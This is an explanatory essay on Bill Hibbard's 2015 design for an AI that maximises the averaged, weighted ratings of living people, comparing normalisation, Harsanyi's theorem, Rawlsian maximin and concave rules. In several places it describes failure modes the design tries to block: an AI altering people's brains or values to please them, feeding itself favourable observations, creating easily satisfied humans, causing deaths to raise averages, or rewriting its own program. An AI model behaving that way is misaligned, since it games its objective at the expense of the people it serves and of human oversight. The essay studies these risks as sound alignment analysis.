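# Bill Hibbard's Proposal for Combining Many People's Values in One AI

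## What Hibbard proposed and how the AI gets a number from each person

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an AI much more capable than people should aim to bring about the futures that living people, as a group, value most. The AI predicts what would follow from each action open to it and estimates how highly each person would rate the result on a scale from 0 to 1. It then averages those numbers, counting everyone equally, and acts to make the average as high as possible. Hibbard first put the book online in November 2014 and revised it a year later. Chapter 7, "Learning Human Values", describes the design, and chapter 10 returns to its politics.

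### How the proposal developed

Hibbard is an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the principal author of Vis5D, software that let scientists move around inside a weather simulation. His proposal reflects that background by having simulated people explore simulated futures.

Hibbard's first attempt was much simpler. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a magazine column, Hibbard (2001) proposed that engineers train machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more capable machines as their source of reward. He already distrusted averages, and warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He preferred the model of a mother who puts her energy where her children need it.

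The column's idea failed for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that such an AI would get more reward by modifying people until they were easy to satisfy. He presented a replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) at AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence. That paper introduced the ratings from 0 to 1 and the averaged goal. It won a prize for the conference's best safety paper, but Hibbard (2019) wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that it was then "largely forgotten". Chapter 7 of the book expands on the paper.

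### Why the AI needs a utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI should prefer. Hibbard calls an outcome a history, meaning a whole sequence of the AI's actions and the observations it receives. The AI weights the numbers by probability, discounts later ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

Hibbard argues for assigning numerical values to outcomes by showing how rules can fail. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A robot police officer watching a hitman take aim may break this law whether it shoots or holds fire. Hibbard instead gives each outcome a value: 1 if hitman and victim are both unhurt, 0.8 if only the hitman dies, 0.2 if only the victim dies, 0 if both die, and values in between for wounds. These numbers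 are open to dispute, but they give the robot a way to decide. With the probabilities Hibbard assumes, shooting has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

More generally, an AI that can always choose behaves as if it had a utility function, because any complete and transitive preferences over histories fit some utility function. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the AI either prefers one or is indifferent. An AI with gaps in its preferences may have no basis for a choice. Hibbard compares it to a voter who knows nothing about either candidate, which is different from knowing both and finding them equally good. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. An AI whose preferences run in a circle has no best option. The utility function need not be simple. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*,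 a 2015 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hibbard complained that people hear "utility function" and think of a plain weighted sum.

Hibbard admitted in the conference paper that people's values do not meet the preconditions for a utility function. Asking each person for a number avoids this problem formally, because numbers always have a complete and transitive order. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will still give three numbers, but those numbers cannot represent the circular preference. They may not mean much as a result.

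### An agent that watches

Hibbard thinks people can't write down what they value. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces and the researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had turned down. Many of the men readily explained their reasons for a choice they had never made. Hibbard would rather have an AI learn values statistically, as translation programs learn a language from large samples of real use.

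This is circular, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is unsafe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore splits the work between two agents. The first only observes. It takes in a long record of people interacting with each other and their surroundings, and searches for the computer program that best explains the record, favouring shorter programs. That program becomes its model of the world. It includes a simulation of each person, called a model human, which the AI can later question in that person's place.

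A record with no AI actions in it would reveal little about how people respond to an AI. Hibbard therefore adds many surrogate agents, each of which talks with one person and never with another surrogate. He argues that this keeps any of them from learning enough about society to become dangerous. He also proves that the watching agent has nothing to gain from a false report, since it scores programs only by their length and their fit to a record that is already complete. The proof holds for the agent as he defines it, but the scheme depends on a good deal of outside help. In the conference paper, the surrogates are "safe, human-level" AIs, so someone must already know how to build those.

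The AI computes its goal from the learned model, not directly from its sensors. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) illustrated the reason with his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were really doing. An AI that scored its raw observations could maximize its score by feeding itself favorable ones.

### An agent that asks and acts

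The second agent acts in the world. For each future it considers, it asks every model human for a rating between 0 and 1. The simulation has randomness in it, so the same question can draw different answers, and the AI takes their average:

rating of person d = Σ P(z) · w(z) / Σ P(z)

Here z is one way the simulated exchange could go, P(z) is its probability, and w(z) is the number that the model human names at the end. The sums include only exchanges that produce an answer within a time limit, and dividing by their total probability adjusts for the exchanges left out. Suppose a model human says 0.8 with probability 0.5, says 0.6 with probability 0.3, and otherwise gives no answer. The rating is (0.40 + 0.18) / 0.80, or 0.725.

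Hibbard gives two versions of this formula, and the difference between them is important. In equation 7.7, the model human lives in the future under consideration and rates recent experience there. This version has the same flaw as the 2001 scheme, because the AI could raise the rating by altering the person. One of the book's drawings shows an AI performing brain surgery on the human it is supposed to help.

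Equation 7.9 uses models of present-day people, instead of future people, to rate possible futures. The AI runs two copies of its world model, one set in the future and one in the present, and connects them with visualisation software. Each modelled present-day person navigates a short stretch of the simulated future, looking and listening, and then rates it with a number. The AI gains nothing by making people easier to please, because the judges are people as they were before it acted. They may still approve of futures in which their values change, and in his 2019 essay Hibbard called it "an interesting question" how they would rate such futures.

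The remaining equations are bookkeeping. The AI averages over its uncertainty about each person's present state (7.10), over the people on the list (7.11) and over the detailed ways in which the future could turn out (7.12). The result depends on three histories:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′)

The first argument of u, hₘ, is the record from which the AI learned its model. The second, hₓ, determines the date at which people's values are taken, and the third, h′, is the future being judged. Equation 7.13 sets hₓ to the present, hₘ, so the AI maximises u(hₘ, hₘ, h′).

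Hibbard acknowledges a drawback of judging from a distance, which is that the model human sees the future without living in it. Present values also go out of date. Hibbard doubts that anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, so he has the AI relearn people's values periodically. That again gives the AI an incentive to tamper with those values, so in chapter 8 he adds a filter. After an action, the AI rates the events that followed using the values people held just before it, then rates the same events using the values they held later. If the later ratings are higher, the AI attributes the rise to a change in the people and gives the action a value of 0. The strictest form of the test allows no rise at any later date, and two looser forms look at the average or the trend. A school programme that people came to appreciate only by going through it would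 fail the strict test, just as a propaganda campaign would.

### Whose ratings count

Hibbard uses D to denote the list of people whose ratings enter the utility function. The designers draw up this list before the second agent starts work. For young children and anyone else who is not competent to judge a future, the ratings come from models of their parents or guardians.

D holds people who are alive at the start. This prevents a second kind of cheating, in which the AI raises its average by creating crowds of new humans who are easily pleased. Hibbard still wants the list to keep up with humanity, so he suggests that existing members decide by consensus who else counts as human. Candidates would include babies and beings "created by novel means." He doesn't specify how close to unanimous the consensus must be. The designers' first list matters a lot, because anyone they leave out gets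 in only if the people already on it agree. The dead stay on the list with a rating of 0.

People can also opt out at either of two levels. At the first, a person has no surrogate agent, but the watching agent still observes and models them, perhaps less accurately, and their rating still counts. At the second, the AI builds no model of the person and observes them only incidentally, for instance when they talk with a friend who has not opted out. They then have no direct influence on what the AI does, and Hibbard says their only protection is other people's compassion.

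In the preface, Hibbard calls the scheme "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his own somewhat libertarian instincts. He argues that powerful AI will be intrusive in any case, and that people might accept being modelled in exchange for having their values represented. He also acknowledges that the equations would take more resources to compute exactly than this universe has, so a real system would have to sample possible futures and break its world model into simpler modules.

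### How well AI predicts one person's answers

The scheme relies on model humans who answer as the real people would. Nobody has built Hibbard's learner, but researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to stand in for particular survey respondents, and have measured the results. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) examined four public datasets. In one, 2,058 people answered more than 500 questions and answered 88 of them twice.

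Ahn and colleagues took each person's answer, subtracted the average answer to that question, and studied what remained. About 61 per cent of the remaining variation was stable from one occasion to the next. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like a person's taste for jazz or dislike of cilantro. The LLM recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody scored higher than the LLM.

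Other published scores look far better. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that their AI agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But Ahn and colleagues point out that making the same prediction for every participant can also do well on such a measure.

This is far from what Hibbard needs, which is each person's rating of futures that no one has ever described to them. The LLM did better on the closest match in the data, a set of ten questions about support for policies, where it recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part. On another of the datasets, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than GPT-4.1, though stronger systems have come out since. Hibbard's AI would also have far more information about each person than a questionnaire provides, since he expected it to get to know people the way long-married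 couples know each other. The questionnaires also contain more information than the LLMs extracted, since an ordinary statistical regression on the same records explained almost three times as much of the variation between people. But the regression learned from other people's answers to the same question, and no such answers exist for a future that nobody has rated.

How much the shortfall matters depends on what the AI does with the ratings. If it takes a plain average, errors about individuals cancel out as long as the predictions are right on average, which LLMs are better at than predicting individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that simulated respondents can reproduce average effects while revealing little about which individuals differ from the average. The errors do not cancel if the AI has to find the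 people who would hate a given future. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues studied, the predictions typically had only 49 to 63 per cent of the spread of the real answers, so the AI is most likely to miss people at the extremes.

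## Counting everyone equally on a scale from 0 to 1

Once every model human has rated a possible future, the AI has to turn all the ratings into one number. Equation 7.11 does this with an ordinary average. The AI adds the ratings of everyone in the set D and divides by the number of people, |D|:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = Σ u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

The term after the Σ is person d's rating. The histories h′ and hₓ mean the same as before, z′ is one detailed way h′ could unfold, and h_d(z′) is d's part in z′.

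Suppose D holds only three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, and the AI can bring about one of three futures.

| Future | Ana | Ben | Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.683 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

X wins narrowly. If Y were chosen instead, Ana would lose 0.2, Ben would lose 0.1 and Chen would gain 0.25, a net loss of 0.05.

### Hibbard's case for the average

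In section 7.4 of the book, Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists" for simply adding up people's utilities. He adds them anyway, because an AI that can't combine several people's values can serve only one person, and a powerful AI would make that person a dictator. This is a good argument for combining values, but not specifically for averaging them, since people could instead vote on a ranking of the futures without adding utilities.

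To count everyone equally, Hibbard relies on the rule that every rating must lie between 0 and 1. In the 2012 conference paper, Hibbard assumed that these limits put people on a common footing, because there was no unambiguous way to do this. The book likens the limits to "one person, one vote". Nobody can add more than 1 to the sum, however strongly they feel, so in a population of a million nobody can move the average by more than a millionth.

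Hibbard uses the average partly to balance people's interests. Values that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding catastrophe, create large differences between the averages for different futures. Where people disagree, one person's self-interest offsets another's. Someone who rates every future the same has no influence, because their ratings shift every average by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

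Averaging also filters out noise. People's values shift with their recent experience, and their quick reactions may conflict with what they conclude after slow thought. If these errors are independent from person to person, they mostly cancel. When individual ratings are typically off by 0.2, the average of 10,000 of them is off by about 0.002, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of people.

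Averaging doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares. If a flaw in the visualisation software leads every model human to overrate a future by 0.1, the average will be 0.1 too high no matter how many people are in D. Successful propaganda would have the same effect. In the example, a shared error of 0.02 in Y's favour would be enough to make Y the winner.

### Why utilities have no common unit

Equal limits don't guarantee that 0.1 means as much from Chen as from Ana. In economics, a utility function usually represents someone's choices between gambles. If Ana's ratings are utilities in this sense, Ana is indifferent between getting Y for certain and taking a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Z, because 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But the numbers 13, 11 and 8 would describe the same preferences. So would any others made by multiplying Ana's ratings by a positive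 number and adding a constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Ana's choices show that Y lies three-fifths of the way from Z to X, but not how much that distance matters compared with anything in Chen's life.

Averaging works without a natural zero, since only differences between futures affect the choice, but the lack of a natural unit is a problem. If one point on Chen's scale is worth more than 1.2 points on Ana's and Ben's, then Chen's gain of 0.25 outweighs their combined loss of 0.30, and Y is the better future. Deciding whether it is worth that much requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Many economists reject such comparisons, but Yew-Kwang Ng defends them. In the essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng draws on the idea of the smallest increase in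 happiness that a person can perceive.

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, restate exactly. Assume that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. Assume also that society is indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and prefers one gamble to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then society's utility must have the form

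w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities, c is a constant and every weight w is positive.

This supports the general form of equation 7.11 but does not determine the weights. The weights also depend on the scale chosen for each person, so doubling all of Chen's utilities would halve Chen's weight. Giving Chen a weight of 1.3 and the others a weight of 1 fits the theorem as well as giving everyone a weight of 1, and it makes Y the winner.

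Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. He argued that someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. The expected utility of that gamble is the plain average of everyone's utilities. This is a good reason to count people equally, but to work out the average, the judge must already have put Ana's life and Chen's life on one scale.

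Amartya Sen and later Weymark raised a deeper objection, which Karni and Weymark summarise. The axioms constrain only people's preferences, and a curved transformation of a utility function represents the same preferences. If we use the curved versions, society's ranking no longer comes from a weighted sum of people's utilities. Interpreting the theorem as being about adding up well-being therefore requires a further assumption.

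### Stretching every scale to the same length

One way to fix the units is range normalisation, which rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens proposed adding these scores and showed that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened set of the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions for collective choice. Their main change to these conditions was to let the strength of people's preferences count.

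Range normalisation changes the result in the example:

| Future | Ana | Ben | Chen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.728 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

Chen's original ratings ran only from 0.2 to 0.5, so stretching them more than triples the differences between them. Ana's differences only double.

Karni and Weymark interpret these numbers in terms of gambles. For Chen, moving from X to Y is as good as raising the chance of Chen's favourite future from 0 to 83 per cent, with the least favourite as the alternative. The same move is equivalent to a drop of 40 percentage points for Ana and 25 for Ben, so Chen's gain is larger than their combined losses. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating equal changes in probability as equal gains is an ethical choice. It treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't.

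Hibbard's bounded scale is weaker than range normalisation, because nobody's ratings have to reach 0 or 1. This is sometimes an advantage. If Chen's ratings had been 0.50, 0.51 and 0.50, range normalisation would have given this slight preference as much weight as a preference between life and death.

The stretched numbers also depend on which futures are on the list. Suppose the AI discovers that Z is impossible. With only X and Y left, Ana and Ben score X at 1 and Y at 0, Chen does the reverse, and X wins with an average of 0.667 to Y's 0.333. Removing the future that came last has changed the winner. The average of the unstretched ratings picks X with or without Z.

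One remedy is to have each person's scale cover every future that could arise, not just those in the current decision. If all model humans gave 0 to the worst future they could conceive of and 1 to the best, Hibbard's ratings would already work this way. But he doesn't ask them to do this, and people might differ greatly in how extreme a future they can imagine.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that range is the wrong thing to equalise. They mainly discuss how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh the options, but the mathematics also applies to comparisons between people. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer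 comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying.

The theory against lying classes nearly all acts as either permitted or forbidden, so a single lie is at the bottom of its range. Range normalisation makes that lie as bad as the ten billion lives of agony. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if she had only 0.000001 per cent confidence in the theory. Among people, someone who sees every future as either fine or intolerable would have a similar advantage over someone who makes finer distinctions.

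Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to equalise variance, a measure of how widely all of a person's ratings spread around their average. They want each person to have an equal say, which they measure by how far the person's ratings are from a set of identical ratings. With ordinary straight-line distance, this means equalising variance, although another definition of distance means equalising range instead. A second argument, based on how much a voter can expect to gain from a little extra voting power, also favours variance, and they tentatively settle on it.

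In the example, variance normalisation gives X an average of 0.24, Y 0.35 and Z −0.59, so Y wins again. But this calculation gives the three futures equal weight. Hibbard's AI would have to decide how much weight to give each of an enormous number of possible futures, and its choice would affect how much influence each person has.

### Exaggerated ratings

Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. If Chen rates X at 0 instead of 0.2 on the original scale, X's average falls to 0.633 and Y wins. Ana can respond by rating Y at 0, which lowers Y's average to 0.417 and puts X back in front. Even if Chen then raises his rating of Y to 1, Y's average reaches only 0.60, still below X's. When everyone exaggerates like this, the ratings move towards 0 and 1, and the average becomes a count of how many people approve of each future.

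Range normalisation blocks Chen's trick, because X already scores 0 for Chen, but it doesn't block Ana's. If Ana falsely rates Y no higher than Z, Y drops to 0.528 and X wins. The same lie works under variance normalisation. According to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator or sometimes passes over an option everyone would prefer.

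Hibbard's AI gets its ratings from simulations of people, so the real Chen can't submit dishonest ones. But if Chen would exaggerate when asked, an accurate model of Chen would exaggerate too. Chen would presumably know what the ratings are for, since the scheme depends on public consent.

### Whether people use numerical scales alike

Even honest people may use numbers differently. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured this among 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to answer 33 questions about their own well-being. They also answered 18 calibration questions, designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Half were visual, such as how dark a grey circle was. For the other half, participants read a description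 of a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and rated it.

People who gave higher numbers to the pictures tended to give higher numbers to their own lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle is unrelated to how someone's life is going. People whose answers varied more on the pictures also tended to vary more on well-being, again with a correlation of 0.12. For the described situations, the two correlations were 0.39 and 0.46, though some of that may come from people filling in missing details from their own lives.

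Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers describe most of a person's habits in using a rating scale fairly well: a shift, which moves all the answers up or down, and a stretch, which spreads them out or squeezes them together. About three-fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one kind of question to another. Adjusting for differences in scale use and for random error reduced the measured variance in well-being by more than half.

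A shift is harmless in Hibbard's average because it raises all of a person's ratings equally, but a stretch changes how much the person counts. Someone who habitually spreads their ratings 20 per cent wider has 20 per cent more influence. In the example, an adjustment of roughly that size to Chen's scale decides between X and Y. Unfortunately, stretch is also more stable than shift. When people repeated the exercise about seven weeks later, nearly 90 per cent of the variation in stretch persisted, compared with about half of the variation in shift.

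This would matter less in a large population if wide and narrow raters wanted the same things on average. But Benjamin and colleagues found that the spread of people's answers varied with characteristics such as age, income, education and religiousness, so whole groups could gain or lose influence. Barrington-Leigh (2024) likewise found that some people don't use the full life-satisfaction scale, and that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who they are.

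Kaiser and Lepinteur, in *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, found that people treat the steps on a survey scale as roughly equal. This helps an AI that multiplies ratings by probabilities, but it doesn't show that one person's steps are the same size as another's.

All 3,358 people in the main study were Americans working online, whereas Hibbard's set D is meant to cover humanity. Kaiser (2025), evaluating the study, called it a major innovation in method but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. The method would suit Hibbard's AI, which could show every model human the same grey circles and correct for each one's stretch. Variance normalisation is cruder, because it can't distinguish timid use of the slider from mild preferences. Calibration is limited too, because although everyone sees the same circle, nobody knows of a future that is equally good for Ana and Chen.

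### Muehlhauser's question

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), raised the problem of combining values with Hibbard before Hibbard wrote the book. In their letters, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser pointed out that telling an AI to learn and satisfy human values assumes some way of aggregating many people's preferences, and asked how to do it.

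Hibbard agreed that normalising and combining utilities were real technical problems. But he argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a broad range of solutions would also give it the lowest value. An AI built on any of them would not want to exterminate people for their atoms.

Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death. Some even think painless extinction would be better than the present world, including the philosopher David Benatar, who wrote *Better Never to Have Been*, and many who think reducing suffering is the only goal. He also doubted that anyone could specify "human" or "extinction" precisely enough for a machine that takes its instructions literally and can carry them out in ways nobody expected.

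Hibbard partly conceded, dropping the word "broad" from his description of the range of adequate solutions and changing "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal negative". He replied that people who prefer death are usually under some duress, such as illness, abuse or poverty, which a powerful AI could relieve. He dismissed Benatar's view as an inaccurate expression of human values, arguing that natural selection has made people want to survive. Muehlhauser asked whether "human values" then excluded anything people had reached by philosophical reflection. Hibbard didn't answer that, and his equation would count Benatar's rating like anyone else's.

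Hibbard's reply is mostly right about extinction itself. If Ana, Ben and Chen all rate it at 0, it comes last under any positive weights, and a few dissenters in a large population would make little difference. But the AI may still accept some risk of extinction. With the original ratings, a 98 per cent chance of X and a 2 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.686, which is higher than the 0.683 for the certainty of Y. People could prevent such gambles by rating every tolerable future close to 1, but that would leave little of the scale for their other preferences.

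Agreement about extinction also doesn't help with ordinary conflicts. If extinction is added to the list with a value of 0, X still leads on the plain average, and Y still leads under range normalisation, by 0.863 to 0.80. Muehlhauser made a related point by listing other futures that people would hate, such as living in zoos run by AIs or on a drip that keeps them happy. Hibbard said his claim was only about extinction, and that he worried more about an AI that served a narrow group.

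Hibbard also raised a harder case, in which some groups want other groups subjugated or dead. He suggested that designers might need to remove such wishes by "semantic surgery" on the values going into the AI, without altering the people who hold them. Equation 7.11 includes no such step. It counts a high rating for someone else's subjugation in full, and the people who would be subjugated can offset it only with low ratings of their own.

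## Giving more weight to the least satisfied, or to the owners

An average can rank a future first even if it leaves someone badly off, as long as enough other people do well. Future X, for example, has the highest plain average even though Chen is at 0.2. In section 7.5 of the book, Hibbard changes his formula in response to the best-known objection to such results, which comes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

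### Rawls and maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. He argued that they would choose two principles. The first gives everyone an equal right to basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and most benefit the least advantaged. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls meant these principles for the basic institutions of a society.

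Hibbard reads Rawls as offering an alternative to average utilitarianism, the view that the best society is the one with the highest average utility. He turns the alternative into equation 7.14:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = the lowest u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′)) of anyone in D

An AI using this formula follows the maximin rule, which means it tries to bring about the future in which the least satisfied person's rating is highest. The lowest rating is 0.2 in X, 0.45 in Y and 0.5 in Z, so the AI picks Z, which had the lowest plain average. It doesn't need a common unit for people's gains and losses, but it does need to identify who is worst off.

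Equation 7.14 covers only part of what Rawls proposed. It omits liberties, and it uses people's satisfaction instead of their social and economic position, so a dissatisfied rich person would have priority over a satisfied poor person. Hibbard knows that ratings are subjective, but he prefers them because an objective measure would need rules, and perhaps other people's judgement, which could be ambiguous or corrupt.

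Hibbard had once accepted maximin outright. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wrote that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He thought Rawls's principle was a good guide because nobody can foresee life after machines overtake human intelligence.

### Why Hibbard rejects maximin

One of his reasons is political. Mature democracies give extra help to their worst-off citizens, but even the most progressive also help everyone else. An AI that worked only for the least satisfied might not win public support.

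Another problem is that some people may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a fourth person, Dana, rates every future at 0.05. Dana's rating is the lowest in X, Y and Z, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them. If Dana rated Z at 0.06, the AI would choose Z however much everyone else lost. Hibbard had noticed this problem in 2005 but hoped that a superintelligent machine could console anyone who was unhappy.

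Deaths cause a similar deadlock. If Chen is going to die whatever the AI does, and the dead count as 0, every future has a lowest rating of 0. If the AI instead leaves the dead out, Chen's death raises the lowest rating in X from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives the AI a reason to cause it.

A standard refinement called leximin, which Hibbard doesn't discuss, would break the deadlocks. When two futures tie on the lowest rating, it compares the second lowest, then the third, and so on. Leximin would still let Dana's gain of 0.01 outweigh any loss to people who are better off.

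### How the dead count

Averages also need a rule for deaths. Suppose the AI deleted dead people from D. With Chen's rating of 0.2, the average for X is 0.70. If Chen died and Ana and Ben didn't mind, the average of their two ratings would be 0.95, so the AI could raise the average by killing Chen. Hibbard instead keeps the dead on the list with a rating of 0, which makes the average 0.633, lower than with Chen alive. His 2005 essay had already proposed counting the dead as maximally unhappy, for the same reason.

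He also considers removing people only once they have actually died, as a fixed step in the AI's program. That wouldn't lead the AI to plan anyone's death, but the step would be inconsistent with the actions the AI chooses to maximise utility. Hibbard worries that this inconsistency might lead the AI to try to rewrite its own program.

As the equations stand, though, the zero rarely applies. Section 7.3 of the book gives a rating of 0 to someone who is dead in hₓ, but equation 7.13 sets hₓ to the present, when everyone in D is alive. The section doesn't mention people who are dead in h′, the future being judged. So if the AI considers a future in which Chen is dead, it uses the present-day model of Chen to rate that future, and the rating can be any number. Section 7.6 discusses the rule as if a predicted death were enough to trigger the zero, but under equation 7.13 Chen's protection is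 the low rating that Chen, and people who care about Chen, would presumably give such a future.

In Chapter 8, the zero could apply to people killed by an action, because that chapter uses ratings from after the action. But the chapter uses those later ratings only in the filter against tampering with people's values, and the filter penalises only increases. A death lowers the later average, which makes the action more likely to pass. It could even hide an increase that the AI produced by manipulating the survivors.

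### The compromise

Hibbard settles on a rule between the average and maximin. Equation 7.15 applies a function f to each rating before averaging:

u(h′, z′, hₓ) = Σ f(u_d(hₓ)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

The function takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another. It must be concave, meaning that it always rises but more and more slowly, so the AI gains more by raising a low rating than a high one. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation and need-based welfare programmes.

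Before the book, Hibbard's *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008) had already moved from maximin to giving unhappiness more weight than happiness. His 2012 conference paper expressed this as a concave function f. In the book, the plain average is an intermediate step toward equation 7.15, which chapter 10 repeats as the politically realistic answer to Rawls.

Hibbard never specifies the function f. The square root is a simple choice, but its slope is infinite at 0, where Hibbard's conditions require a finite slope.

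| Future | Lowest rating | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.799 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.683 | 0.820 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

With the square root, Y wins because Chen's rise from 0.2 to 0.45 now counts for more than what Ana and Ben lose. A gentler curve might not be enough. If the AI raises every rating to the power 0.9, X still wins, but at 0.8 Y does. Whoever picks f therefore decides how much inequality the AI will accept, and Hibbard gives no method for picking it.

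Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, place these rules in one family, with a number α for how strongly a rule avoids inequality. The rule adds utilities at α = 0, multiplies them at α = 1 (the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash), and becomes maximin as α grows without limit. The square root corresponds to α = 0.5. The Nash product would also choose Y, with 0.288 against 0.18 for X and 0.125 for Z. But a single rating of 0 makes the product 0, so it would deadlock over deaths just as maximin does.

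### Low ratings become powerful

Because of the square root, a small change in a rating near 0.1 moves the total three times as much as the same change near 0.9. People can therefore gain influence by sounding less satisfied than they are.

Suppose Ana, who prefers X, reports 0.4 for X, 0.2 for Y and 0 for Z, instead of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. The gap between X and Y is still 0.2, so this would not help X against Y on the plain average. With square roots, X now scores 0.676 and Y 0.671, so X wins.

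Honest people can have the same effect. The habit of giving low numbers, which Benjamin and colleagues measured, is harmless until the AI applies f, but then it usually gives a person extra influence. The concave rule therefore needs people's scales to agree on what counts as a low rating, as well as on the size of a step.

### A gamble that everyone would take

Concave functions cause a different difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the AI can toss a coin for two people. Heads gives them ratings of 1 and 0, and tails gives them 0 and 1. The alternative is a certain rating of 0.4 for each person. Each person's expected rating from the coin toss is 0.5, which is better than 0.4.

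With the square root as f, the AI refuses to toss the coin. In Hibbard's equations, the AI applies f within each possible outcome before weighting the outcomes by their probabilities. Heads and tails each score (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, so the toss scores 0.5. The certain alternative scores √0.4, or about 0.632. If the AI used the plain average instead, it would accept the toss, which would score 0.5 against 0.4 for the alternative.

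If both people want the gamble, refusing it violates a condition of Harsanyi's theorem, that society should follow a preference everyone shares. Whether they want it depends on what the ratings mean. If the ratings are utilities in the economist's sense, which already reflect each person's attitude to risk, then both people prefer the gamble. If a rating only measures how satisfied someone would be with one outcome, a cautious person might prefer the certain 0.4. Hibbard's model humans rate one future at a time and never compare gambles, so his scheme doesn't specify which kind of rating they give.

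Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can object to the toss even if both people want it. One of the two people is certain to end up at 0, even though each has an expected rating of 0.5 beforehand. On this view, the AI should consider how people's lives actually turn out, and the two people agree to the toss only because neither knows who will lose.

The AI could instead work out each person's expected rating and then apply f. The toss would then score √0.5, or 0.707, and the AI would accept it. But once the coin had landed, the result would score only 0.5. If the certain 0.4, which scores √0.4, or 0.632, were still available, the AI would prefer to switch to it, even though it had known the risk when it accepted the toss.

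### What people choose

Someone behind Rawls's veil faces a similar gamble because they don't know whose life they will get. Rawls thought people in this position would choose maximin, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested using the veil to choose principles for AI. He thought it might lead people to insist that advanced AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which would mean helping the poorest people in the world first.

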